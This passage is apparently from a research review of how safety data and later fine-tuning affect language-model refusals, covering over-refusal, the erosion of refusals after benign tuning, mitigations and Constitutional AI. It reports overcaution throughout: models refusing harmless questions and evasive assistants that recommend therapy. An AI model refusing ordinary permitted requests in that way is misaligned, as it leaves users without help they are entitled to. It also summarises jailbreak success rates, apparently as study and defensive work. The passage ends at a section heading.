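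The problem makes even a careful experiment hard to interpret. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI for turning Llama 3.1 base models into assistants. Its instruction-tuning mixture has 939,344 prompts, of which 110,983 (11.8%) come from safety datasets. The developers tuned the 8-billion-parameter model with and without these datasets. Leaving them out lowered the average score on six safety tests, where higher is safer, from 93.1 to 74.7. No other test score changed by more than two points, so the developers call safety "orthogonal" to the model's other skills.

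A score of 74.7 is surprisingly high for a model trained without safety data. Two other Llama 3 models of the same size, tuned by different developers, scored 43.5 and 47.8 on the same tests. The remaining Tulu data probably taught the model to refuse. They included 100,000 conversations between real users and GPT-4 from the WildChat dataset. Before training, Tulu's developers deleted 5.4% of the GPT-4 conversations because the prompts overlapped with their safety tests. Users had evidently sent GPT-4 many of the prompts that safety researchers use, and GPT-4 presumably refused a good number of them.

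The recipe's other results complicate this explanation. When the developers removed WildChat but kept the safety datasets, the safety score rose slightly, from 93.1 to 95.2. WildChat may still supply refusals when the safety datasets are absent, but testing this would require removing both, and the published comparisons remove only one group of data at a time. Some of the remaining safety could also come from the Llama 3.1 base model, as the previous section suggests.

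Researchers can get a cleaner starting point by finding and removing refusals in the tuning data. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) removed them from the mixture for an earlier Tulu model before adding measured amounts of safety data. This keeps old refusals from hiding the effect of the new ones, but it can also tilt the mixture towards compliance if examples that answer harmful requests stay in.

A general-purpose mixture can also bring safety data into projects that have a different aim. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studied how text about AI in the pretraining data affects a model's behaviour. It reused the first two stages of Olmo 3's post-training. The roughly 2.1 million instruction-tuning examples included 10,957 from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should decline and similar ones that it should answer. Anyone who reuses such a mixture needs to check for datasets like this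 before describing a model as tuned without safety data.

### What a refusal teaches

Most refusals in safety datasets have two parts, an apology such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and a reason. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested what each part contributes. They tuned base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 safety examples (20% of the mixture) from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset. One version of the refusals kept only the apology, another only the reason, and a third both, with the apology first.

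All three versions made Llama refuse nearly all direct harmful requests. It complied with 2% or 3% of the requests in AdvBench and 2% to 6% of those in MaliciousInstruct. But the model trained on apologies and reasons answered 39% of the harmless questions in XSTest, while the model trained on reasons alone answered 71%. Both refused a request to blow up a house, but when asked how to blow up a balloon, the first model refused and warned of harm, while the second gave instructions.

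Reasons that named the specific danger helped more than general ones. Models trained on sentences such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal" answered 80% of the XSTest questions, compared with 66% for models trained on sentences about "this kind of behavior".

A fixed opening seems to cause much of the over-refusal. Kim and Kim added "Thank you for asking!" to the start of every reason in the safety data, and the share of XSTest questions that Llama answered fell from 71% to 44%, even though the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. If every safety response starts with the same words, the model can learn to classify a request as harmful or not at the first word, and the rest of the response follows from that. A single alarming word in the request may then be enough to trigger a refusal. Replacing the standard apology with 15 differently worded ones raised the share somewhat, to 55%.

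The researchers tested the role of alarming words directly by adding the apology only to safety examples that contained one chosen word. When that word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting, down from 88% for the model trained on reasons alone. Its answer rate for questions with "drug", "kill" or "steal" hardly changed. But the model answered fewer questions about money whichever word the researchers chose.

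The effect of adding more refusals also depends on their format. The table shows the share of harmless questions that sound alarming, taken from XSTest and a similar test, OKTest, that Llama 3.1 8B answered.

| Safety examples | Share of mixture | Apology only | Reason only | Apology and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 20% | 46% | 65% | 40% |
| 512 | 33% | 32% | 71% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 50% | 25% | 67% | 36% |
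| 2,048 | 67% | 18% | 66% | 34% |

Using eight times as much safety data cut the share of questions answered by more than half when the refusals were bare apologies, but barely changed it when they gave only reasons. Compliance with direct harmful requests was already so low at 256 examples that more data could hardly reduce it. Adding more bare apologies would therefore have made the model less helpful while barely improving its safety on these requests.

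These results suggest a cause for the exaggerated safety in the original LLaMA experiment, which used the same dataset. Kim and Kim found in a string search that 1,922 of the dataset's 2,163 responses start with a standard refusal and continue with an explanation. Bianchi and colleagues' explanation, a lack of harmless counterexamples, may well be right too.

Training on reasons alone is not always as safe as training on apologies and reasons. With 512 safety examples, the Mistral model trained on reasons alone complied with 12% of MaliciousInstruct requests, compared with 3% for the model trained on both. The gap was smaller at most other dataset sizes and on AdvBench. The sweep starts at 256 examples, so it does not show how harmful the models would have been without any safety data. Mistral's official instruction-tuned version complied with 69% of AdvBench requests and 78% of MaliciousInstruct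 requests, which gives a rough idea of what is possible, but Mistral hasn't disclosed what safety data it used, if any.

### Numbers, proportions and counterexamples

Developers who publish their recipes use very different amounts of safety data.

| Recipe | Safety examples | Share of mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues, smallest amount they consider sufficient | 500 | 2.4% |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 89,642 | 4.0% |
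| Bianchi and colleagues, largest amount | 2,000 | 9.1% |
| Tulu 3 | 110,983 | 11.8% |
| Kim and Kim, main experiment | 256 | 20% |

The number of safety examples varies by a factor of more than 400, but their share of the training data varies only by a factor of about eight. The rows are not quite comparable, because the Tulu and Olmo datasets include harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Bianchi and colleagues also repeat the examples four times during training, and Kim and Kim repeat them ten times.

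The LLaMA experiment can't show whether the number of safety examples or their share of the data matters more, since both rose together. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), about a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, helps separate them. Its developers went from 50 harmful seed prompts to 465, which gave them 1,539 refusals. They left the amount of general data unchanged, so its share of the mixture fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and exaggerated safety nearly doubled. Restoring the share of general data fixed most of the problem without removing any refusals from the training data. The model still wrongly refused some questions about helping a friend in crisis until the developers added more examples of good answers to such questions.

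No single share of safety data works everywhere. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) adds safety data in a stage between pretraining and instruction tuning, where the best share of unsafe prompts was 25%. This was the only share that kept successful attacks below 9%, exaggerated safety below 10% and general performance above 81%.

Harmless requests that look harmful probably reduce exaggerated safety better than ordinary instructions do, because they show the model the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. The Tulu developers found that CoCoNot's pairs of similar requests helped in this way. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that about 1,000 safety examples were enough for models that reason at length before answering. Adding 100 harmless examples greatly reduced exaggerated safety, and attacks still succeeded only 4.0% to 7.3% of the time.

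Adding harmless prompts to safety data can reduce unnecessary refusals but make a model more vulnerable to jailbreaks. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on difficult harmful prompts, either alone or mixed with an equal number of harmless prompts in the style of jailbreaks. The model refused 74% to 84% of such harmless prompts after training on harmful prompts alone, and 30% to 51% after training on the mixture. But the success rate of real jailbreaks rose from 2.1% to 5.1% in one version and from 3.1% to 7.9% in another. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much damage a successful jailbreak could do.

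Poor safety data can itself do harm. Further tuning on school mathematics can weaken a chat model's existing safety training, and *DataRx* (2026) mixes safety examples into that tuning. A few examples from the Aegis dataset made attacks much less successful, although adding more sometimes reversed part of the gain. With examples from the BeaverTails dataset, the models became less safe as the share of safety data grew. *DataRx* attributes these results to noisy examples in BeaverTails and narrow coverage in the Aegis sample.

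Published comparisons of training with and without safety data don't always measure safety. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes adding up to 100,000 safety examples to a mixture of 100,000 reasoning problems. The average score on nine capability tests rose from 39.2 to 40.9, mostly because of a large gain on AlpacaEval. The safety examples probably helped there because they contained ordinary conversation, which the reasoning problems lacked. The comparison includes no safety score, so it shows only that the safety data did not make the model less capable.

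A few hundred examples also offer much less protection against users who try to get around refusals. Bianchi and colleagues tested only direct requests and expected that experts would find ways past their models' refusals. Kim and Kim's Llama model trained with apologies and reasons complied with 2% of AdvBench requests, but with an average of 21% on four harder benchmarks, including WildJailbreak's prompts based on real jailbreak tactics. Developers can lower such rates with safety data that contain the same tactics. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the whole WildJailbreak dataset complied with 1.7% of harmful jailbreak prompts and refused 1.6% of harmless ones. However, the training and test prompts came from the same project, and attackers who invent new tactics would probably succeed more often.

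## Safety training first, helpfulness training second

A chat model that has already had safety training often answers more harmful requests after further tuning on harmless data. In one experiment below, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful response rose from about a tenth to four-fifths, but in others it hardly changed. This order of training is common because people who adapt a model for their own use usually start from a version its developer has already safety-trained, then tune it on data such as customer emails or school mathematics that contains no refusals.

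As in a first tuning, the loss doesn't depend on how the model answers requests outside the training data, so the model keeps its earlier refusals only if fitting the new data happens not to change them.

### The 2023 experiments

The best-known early evidence is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), by Qi, Zeng and colleagues. They tuned two chat models, Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The harmless datasets included Alpaca, Dolly (a similar collection from Databricks) and a set of instructions about images. For Llama 2, they followed Meta's official recipe and updated all the weights. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's tuning service let them choose only the number of epochs, or passes through the data.

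They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 for harm, given the policy and the instruction. Both models became less safe after tuning on harmless data, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's harm scores rose across the test's categories after tuning on Alpaca.

Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes. The model might forget its safety training as new examples overwrite it, or training for helpfulness might conflict with harmlessness. If forgetting is the main cause, almost any new data should weaken safety somewhat, and the model might stop detecting that a request is harmful. If the conflict is the main cause, examples of answering everyday requests should weaken safety more than algebra examples do, and the model might detect the harm but comply anyway.

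### Complying more while still detecting harm

Newer chat models also become less safe after instruction tuning. For *DataShield* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tuned three of them for three epochs on 10,000 random examples from Alpaca or Dolly. The table shows what share of the harmful requests in each of three test sets got a harmful response, as judged by Llama Guard 3.

| Chat model | Tuning data | DirectHarm4 | HarmBench | HEx-PHI |
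|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 12.8% | 3.5% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Alpaca | 23.8% | 21.5% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Dolly | 79.0% | 77.5% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 11.0% | 9.5% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Alpaca | 61.8% | 47.5% | 34.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dolly | 80.5% | 80.0% | 59.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 9.5% | 6.5% | 10.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alpaca | 61.8% | 51.5% | 51.4% |

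Llama 3's rate of harmful compliance on HarmBench rose sixfold after fine-tuning on Alpaca, so Zhang and colleagues are too generous in saying that Alpaca caused no obvious drop in the model's safety.

To find out whether tuning had stopped the model from noticing harm, they looked for two directions in the internal activations of Llama 3 8B. They found both by subtracting averages, as Kissane and colleagues did for the refusal direction. The first, $d$, runs from 100 harmful prompts to 100 harmless ones, measured at the last token. For the second, $v$, they paired harmful prompts with two responses each, one that complied and one that refused, and averaged the activations over the tokens of each response:

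$$v = \bar h_{\text{comply}} - \bar h_{\text{refuse}}.$$

In the middle layers, these directions were nearly at right angles, so a model's activations could move far along one without moving much along the other.

They then ran the DirectHarm4 prompts through the model before and after harmless tuning, and measured how far the activations lay along each direction. After tuning, the activations had moved only slightly along $d$, towards those of harmless prompts, but much further along $v$, towards compliance. The small shift along $d$ didn't show whether the model still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, so the researchers also plotted the activations for both in two dimensions. The two groups remained clearly separate after tuning.

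These results favour a conflict with helpfulness over simple forgetting, but they don't prove it. The two directions have no common unit, so a bigger movement along one may not mean a bigger change in behaviour. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different collections and could differ in topic or style as well as in harm. And a model can represent something without using it in its answers, as Laubrock found with negated statements. A stronger test would be to push the tuned model's activations back along $v$ and check whether the model starts refusing again.

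### When a broken answer counts as a harmful one

Some of the reported damage may not be a loss of safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues argue that researchers often choose their training settings arbitrarily. They think researchers should choose settings that make the model better at a task, because a developer would.

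They tuned four chat models on Alpaca and on four datasets whose answers a program can check. Those four were school mathematics problems (GSM8K), advanced science questions with worked reasoning, multiple-choice school science questions (ARC) and true-or-false reading questions (BoolQ). They tried four configurations for each pair of model and dataset, and tested every model on 1,840 harmful prompts after each of five epochs.

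The multiple-choice data caused the most trouble. ARC trains a model to reply with a single letter, and Qwen 3 4B began to reply to harmful requests that way too. Llama Guard classified many of these one-letter replies as unsafe. The measured harm rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7% for the version with the best accuracy on ARC, and from 6.8% to 35.8% for Qwen 3 8B. A single letter doesn't help anyone carry out a harmful request, so these scores mostly reflect a model that has lost the ability to hold a conversation. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend also reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable another language model finds the text, because it rises when responses stop making sense.

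Mathematics did little damage. The next table gives the harm rates before tuning on GSM8K and for the version with the best accuracy afterwards.

| Chat model | Harm before | Harm after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 9.7% | 35.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 45.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 57.7% | 72.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 44.4% | 76.8% |

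Harm usually rose during the first one or two epochs and then fell, while accuracy kept improving. A researcher who stopped after one epoch could therefore report a loss of safety that the finished model doesn't have. Vishnubhotla and colleagues have no explanation for the recovery. One possibility is that longer training narrows the model's responses, so that even coherent answers to harmful requests contain less usable detail.

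The choice of test or judge can reverse the result. After tuning on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of clearly malicious prompts from BeaverTails. Among models tuned on Alpaca, a judge that measured compliance usually gave higher rates than Llama Guard, because a model can respond to a harmful request without writing anything harmful. For the smallest Llama, harm fell between the first and last epochs while compliance rose.

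These problems don't account for the *DataShield* results. Alpaca and Dolly train a model to write ordinary prose, so one-letter replies are unlikely, and the increases were large on all three test sets. But both teams relied on Llama Guard as the judge, and a second judge would make the *DataShield* figures more convincing.

### Why the results differ

The content of the new data greatly affects how often a model still refuses harmful requests. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) compares two versions of the same chat model, Llama 3.2 3B, tuned with the same recipe on different datasets. The model refused 97.8% of harmful requests after tuning on GSM8K, a set of math problems, but only 49.6% after tuning on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. If changing the weights were enough to cause the damage, the math data should have caused more of it.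 Tuning on general instructions seems to strengthen the habit of answering whatever a user asks.

In *DataShield*, Zhang and colleagues similarly found that open-ended questions were the most likely to reduce safety, and that the damaging examples tended to have longer answers. Training on Dolly also reduced safety more than training on Alpaca in both Llama models. Part of this gap could be because people wrote Dolly's answers, whereas an OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's and may have included some refusals.

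The amount of training matters even when the training data is mathematics. The next table compares three results for the same chat model, Llama 3.1 8B. The third comes from *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026).

| Study | Tuning data | Epochs | Harm before | Harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 10,000 Dolly examples | 3 | 7.9% | 59.7% |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | GSM8K | up to 5 | 5.1% | 6.9% |
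| Goel and colleagues | GSM8K | 20 | 0.3% | 12.3% |

The first and third studies used HEx-PHI, a set of harmful instructions from Qi's team, while the second used its own mixture of prompts. The judges differed too, so small gaps between the rows mean little. Twenty epochs is a lot of training, and it lowered Llama's accuracy on the mathematics test from 79.4% to 73.6%. Four of the five models in the study got worse at mathematics. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tie safety tests to a task because a developer who checked accuracy wouldn't have released those four.

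Tuning on more examples doesn't always raise the harm rate. Llama 3's rate on DirectHarm4 was 36.8% with 1,000 random Alpaca examples and 23.8% with 10,000. Llama 3.1 showed the opposite pattern, with its rate rising from 26.3% to 61.8% with the larger sample.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also affects the result. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) tuned models on selected harmless examples and found that harm rose to a plateau at learning rates above $5 \times 10^{-5}$. *DataShield* used twice that rate, and *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), which is mainly about pruning, used ten times that rate for one epoch on Dolly. Its three unpruned models then scored between 0.20 and 0.30 on StrongREJECT. The threshold probably isn't universal, because a suitable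 learning rate depends on the model and on how many of its weights the training changes. But part of the damage in published experiments may come from settings that a cautious developer wouldn't use.

As a control to separate the effect of further training from the effect of its content, Khursheed and colleagues tuned on the same amount of benign data as they used in their helpful-only training. Harmful compliance stayed low. So further training doesn't produce a helpful-only model by itself, and the content of the data must account for most of the effect of helpful-only training.

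*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar control for a newer chat model, Qwen 3.5 9B. The original model refused 87.1% of harmful requests, a version tuned only on harmless data refused 78.6%, and a version tuned only on harmful data refused 62.3%. The drop after harmless tuning was about a third as large as the drop after harmful tuning, but the set of requests was small, and the drop after harmless tuning is within the noise.

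These controls and the *DataShield* results can both be right, because benign data includes geometry problems as well as thousands of long, compliant answers to open questions. A developer who says that tuning on benign data left a model safe needs to specify the data, the number of epochs and the learning rate.

### Moving safety to an earlier stage

If later tuning can undo safety training, developers could try teaching safety earlier, as in *Safety Pretraining*. The hope is that safe behavior learned from the start will be harder to remove than refusals added at the end.

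The mathematics experiments by Khursheed and colleagues don't show that refusals last longer when they are learned in pretraining. Some base models kept refusing after training on GSM8K, but Llama 3.2 3B, which had its safety training at the usual stage, also kept nearly all its refusals. A better test would put the same safety data early in one model's training and late in another's, tune both on a dataset like Dolly, and compare how many harmful requests each then answers.

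The effects of early training can also fade. *Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) summarises a result from *Alignment Pretraining*, in which training on text about well-behaved AI lowered a model's misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training then weakened the effect.

Seawell and colleagues tested how well the effects of another kind of early training persist after later tuning. They started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and instruction tuning. They then tuned one copy on 5,000 Dolly examples and another on 5,000 programming examples, with the same settings. The main test, ANIMA, presents situations that involve animals, and a judge model scores the moral reasoning in each response.

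| Later training | English ANIMA questions | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 38.6% |
| Dolly | 35.7% | 22.9% |
| Programming | 65.2% | 48.6% |

On the English questions, the model tuned on Dolly scored about 25 points below the starting model, with a 95% confidence interval of 16 to 33 points. The programming version didn't differ significantly from the starting model. In one question, a landowner asks about managing several hundred wild horses. The Dolly version recommended culling and fencing, estimated the cost, and didn't mention the horses' welfare. The programming version also listed culling but discussed humane methods and alternatives such as fertility control.

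The Dolly examples produced this effect by training a style of answering that leaves out compassion, and they didn't need to contain arguments against it. Seawell and colleagues suggest that any value missing from the helpfulness data is at risk, which is plausible but goes well beyond the one model and one value they studied.

The experiment doesn't include an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B without the compassion texts, so it can't show how much of the 60.2% came from mid-training. Some of the drop may also come from a general loss of ability. On ANIMA's control questions, the Dolly version scored 22%, compared with 56% for the starting model and 78% for the programming version. Seawell and colleagues acknowledge this and the uneven quality of Dolly's answers.

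Reinforcement learning did more damage with fewer examples. The model scored 15.4% on the English questions after training on 1,500 helpfulness prompts, and 30.3% after training on 1,500 programming prompts. Programming data did less harm here, but it still did not preserve the compassion. The two runs also used different reward models, so either the prompts or the rewards could explain the gap.

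A second test, MORU, covers moral reasoning more broadly, but its results are less reliable. The programming version beat the Dolly version by 25.5 points on 67 English questions. In a separate run that included the same questions along with Malay and Hindi ones, its lead in English was only 2.8 points, which is not statistically significant. The study attributes the lack of an advantage in the combined score mainly to poor Hindi answers, but most of the advantage had already disappeared in English.

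*Helpfulness Hurts* tests whether a model raises a moral consideration that the user didn't ask about, not whether it refuses harmful requests. A model could stop raising such considerations and still refuse to explain how to make a bomb. The study shows that a value taught before instruction tuning may not survive it, but it doesn't show whether refusals would fade as much.

### Mixing in safety examples and filtering the data

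The simplest remedy is to include some safety examples in the later tuning. The loss then covers some harmful requests, so drifting towards answering them raises it. As in a first tuning, the main drawback is exaggerated safety, and the problem of how many examples to include is similar. Poor safety data can also do harm, as in the *DataRx* experiments.

Developers can also remove the harmless examples that do the most damage. *DataShield* scores each training example by how far its answer $y'$ lies from the model's own answer $y$ along the compliance direction:

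$$\text{shift} = \big(h(y') - h(y)\big) \cdot v.$$

To save computing time, the method estimates $h(y)$ from the last token of the prompt instead of generating the model's own answer. It then discards the highest-scoring 20% of examples. For Llama 3.1, this cut harmful responses on DirectHarm4 from 61.8% to 32.5% when the model was tuned on Alpaca, and from 80.5% to 47.0% when it was tuned on Dolly. Both reduced rates are still far above the original model's 11.0%.

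Training on only the 1,000 lowest-scoring Alpaca examples lowered Llama 3's harmful compliance rate from 12.8% to 1.5%. Some of these examples may act like safety data. But if the riskiest answers are long, the safest are probably short, and a model trained on short answers will give less harmful detail. The filter could therefore be removing the answers that make a model useful. The effect on usefulness depends on the task, so a developer should measure task performance before and after filtering.

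### Penalising drift from the safe model

Another approach leaves the data alone and changes the loss, so that training penalises the new model for moving away from the safe one. Goel and colleagues use

$$L = (1 - \beta)\, L_{\text{task}} + \beta\, L_{\text{KL}},$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary instruction-tuning loss and $L_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new model's token probabilities have moved from the original's. A fixed $\beta$ forces a compromise, since a low value protects too little and a high one stops the model from learning the task. Goel and colleagues therefore set it separately for each batch of training examples:

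$$\beta = 0.1 + 0.8\,s,$$

where $s$ is an estimate of risk between 0 and 1. A batch that looks harmless puts 90% of the weight on the task, and one that looks very harmful puts 90% on staying close to the original.

The estimate can come from a judge model that evaluates the responses, or from a simple classifier applied to the original model's activations before that model starts responding. The classifier separated harmful from harmless requests with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training the classifier requires harmful requests, so this method still needs safety data, although the model doesn't have to learn from those data directly.

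The study defines the penalty in two ways. The main text gives $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the new model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original, while the description of the implementation reverses the order. The two can differ a lot. If the original model refuses a request 99% of the time and the new model 50% of the time, the first version gives a penalty of about 1.6 and the second about 0.6, counting only the choice between refusing and complying. The first version gives a heavier penalty to new behaviour that the original model would almost never have produced.

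Goel and colleagues mostly tested the method against deliberately harmful data, but they also tuned five chat models on GSM8K. In the next table, harm is the share of harmful responses on HEx-PHI, and the original harm rates come from the study's main experiment.

| Chat model | Harm: original | Harm: ordinary tuning | Harm: with penalty | Maths: original | Maths: ordinary tuning | Maths: with penalty |
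|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3.5 mini | 1.4% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 86.7% | 65.8% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3% | 12.3% | 2.7% | 79.4% | 73.6% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.0% | 10.7% | 1.0% | 72.6% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.1% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 89.2% | 74.1% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 8.7% | 14.0% | 13.3% | 64.7% | 66.6% | 70.2% |

The penalty prevented most of the damage in the two Llama models but little of it in the two Qwen models. It also led to better mathematics performance than ordinary tuning, probably because it limited the overtraining. Four of the five models were still worse at mathematics than before tuning, so the experiment provides little evidence about the usual trade-off, in which a developer gives up some improvement on a task to keep a model safe.

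On harmless data like this, the risk estimate should stay close to zero and $\beta$ close to 0.1, so most of the benefit probably came from the small constant penalty rather than the adaptive part. The penalty compares the two models only on the training prompts, so when those are all mathematics problems, it protects refusals only to the extent that answering mathematics problems and refusing to help with crimes depend on the same weights.

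Constrained fine-tuning, an older method, penalises changes to the first few tokens of an answer more heavily than changes to later ones, since the first few largely determine whether a model refuses. In the same mathematics experiment, it worked nearly as well for the Llama models, with harm rates of 3.7% and 1.3%. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the harm rate was 20.0%, worse than with ordinary tuning.

These penalties increase memory use more than training time. Constrained fine-tuning took no longer than ordinary tuning but doubled peak memory, because it needs the original model for comparison. The adaptive method with the activation classifier took about as long and used about as much memory. Saving the original model's outputs in advance reduced the adaptive method's peak memory to 1.25 times that of ordinary tuning. With the judge model, training took 17.5% longer. Goel and colleagues estimate that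 the saved outputs take up about 74 GB for 300 long examples, so 10,000 examples of that length would need more than 2 TB unless the developer compresses the outputs.

SafeLoRA corrects the drift after training. It treats the difference in weights between a base model and its safe chat version as the direction of safety training, and projects the new weight changes onto that direction wherever they point too far away from it. This requires the weights of both models but no safety data. In tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues with Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the safest setting reduced harm from 6.9% to 2.5% but also reduced accuracy from 68.5% to 49.7%. The setting with the best accuracy was a much better tradeoff, with 3.2% harm and 67.8% accuracy.

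The results were less favourable elsewhere. On the advanced science questions, SafeLoRA's most accurate version of Llama 3.1 8B gave more harmful responses than the ordinarily tuned version (6.7% compared with 3.6%) and was about four points less accurate. Qwen 3 8B improved in both safety and accuracy on mathematics, but got worse in both on science.

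## Training helpfulness first, or both together

Later helpfulness training can weaken a model's refusals, so a developer might train helpfulness first and then harmlessness, or train both at once. Joint training has worked reasonably well since 2022, even though the two goals call for opposite answers to some requests. There is much less evidence about the effect of training order. Constitutional AI doesn't really test that effect, although it looks like the standard example of training helpfulness first.

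### One preference model for both goals

In the April 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues, preference models trained only on helpfulness did far worse than chance at picking the less harmful response, and those trained only on harmlessness did far worse than chance at picking the more helpful one. Harmlessness data favour withholding help, which is the wrong response to an ordinary question, such as one about gardening.

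Preference models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data did well on both. Bai and colleagues suggest that such a model may in effect classify the request first, then score the responses by whichever standard fits. This is plausible for large models, because their activations already separate ordinary requests from harmful ones fairly well. Bai and colleagues also measured how far a prompt's activations lay from those of ordinary helpfulness prompts. In the 52-billion-parameter model, this distance identified red-team prompts with a score of about 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, without using any harmful examples. With ten harmful examples, the score rose to 0.94.

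Larger preference models were also less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture. The researchers tested seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Besides varying the mixture, they kept the data fixed and changed the weight on harmlessness in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{helpful}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% in the smallest model but by only 1.5% in the largest. A developer can therefore be less exact about the mixture when training a large model.

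A single preference model can be trained for several purposes without conflict. When Bai and colleagues added comparisons of text summaries to the helpfulness and harmlessness data, large models did as well on each task as models trained on that task alone. Harmless responses to red-team prompts usually have to withhold what the user asked for, which good summaries rarely need to do.

### How joint training produced evasive assistants

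A preference model that handles both goals can still train an unbalanced assistant. Earlier in the project, many of the models that Bai and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure.

The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. The assistant's scores on red-team prompts had reached the top of the range in the human comparison data, but its scores on helpfulness prompts were still in the ordinary range, with plenty of room to improve.

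Harmlessness is easier to learn than helpfulness because a model can score very well on almost any red-team prompt just by recognising that the request is harmful and replying with something like "I can't answer that." A helpful reply has to fit the particular request, such as editing an essay, explaining a theorem or planning a holiday.

Bai and colleagues also blamed their data collection method. Each red-teaming conversation continued from the response that the worker had picked as more harmful, so after the first turn the data came from conversations that were already going badly. Because the data contained few sophisticated responses to harmful requests, the preference model learned what to avoid but not what a good response looked like. The researchers wanted the assistant to act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request is harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it, but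 it had little chance to learn this from the data.

Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly corrected the imbalance. This shifted more of the training towards tasks where a stock refusal earns no reward, but it couldn't supply the missing examples of good responses to harmful requests. The researchers planned to have red-teamers choose the best response instead of the worst. In early trials of this, some workers had found it confusing to provoke harmful behaviour while rewarding its absence, which led to errors in the data.

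Some of the apparent conflict between the goals therefore came from the data. No harmless response can satisfy a user who wants a working bomb. But the goals don't conflict when a user is sad about a bad day at work, and an assistant that sends this person to a therapist is neither more helpful nor safer than one that listens.

### The Constitutional AI procedure

Bai and colleagues designed Constitutional AI partly to get rid of these evasive responses. The language model that takes over the judging of harm follows 16 written principles, and a helpful-only model produces much of the training text. The procedure has six steps:

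1. The researchers train a helpful-only model with RLHF.
2. They give it 182,831 red-team prompts, of which people wrote 42,496 and a language model wrote the rest. Its answers are typically harmful.
3. They ask the same model to criticise its answer according to a randomly chosen principle, and then to rewrite the answer. They do this four times for each prompt.
4. They tune a pretrained model on all the rewritten answers, together with the helpful-only model's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts.
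5. The tuned model writes two responses to each red-team prompt, and a feedback model, usually a pretrained one, judges which of them better fits a principle.
6. They train a preference model on these AI judgements of harmlessness and on human judgements of helpfulness. They then use it as the reward for further training of the model from step 4.

In the example about hacking a neighbour's wifi, the helpful-only model's criticism is that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. Its rewritten answer advises strongly against hacking and warns of legal trouble. The new model is trained on the original request followed directly by the rewritten answer, so it learns to give the better answer straight away.

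The first rewrite usually removed most of the harm. Later rewrites kept raising the scores from a preference model trained on harmlessness but lowered the scores from one trained only on helpfulness. This is the same conflict as in the April 2022 experiments, because the helpfulness model gives a lower score to an answer that refuses to help with hacking. The criticism step made little difference for large models, which did almost as well when the researchers asked for a rewrite directly.

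In step 5, the feedback model estimates the probability that one response is better than the other. If it estimates 70%, the preference model learns to predict 70%. In one version, a helpful-only model reasoned in writing before judging, which made its probabilities almost always close to 0 or 1. The researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%, because the assistant otherwise learned to give more extreme responses.

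After step 4, crowdworkers rated the new model as less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than the model trained with RLHF on both kinds of human data. After reinforcement learning, the new model was less harmful than both and almost never evasive. With too much training, though, it became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to red-team prompts.

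### Why this is weak evidence for helpfulness first

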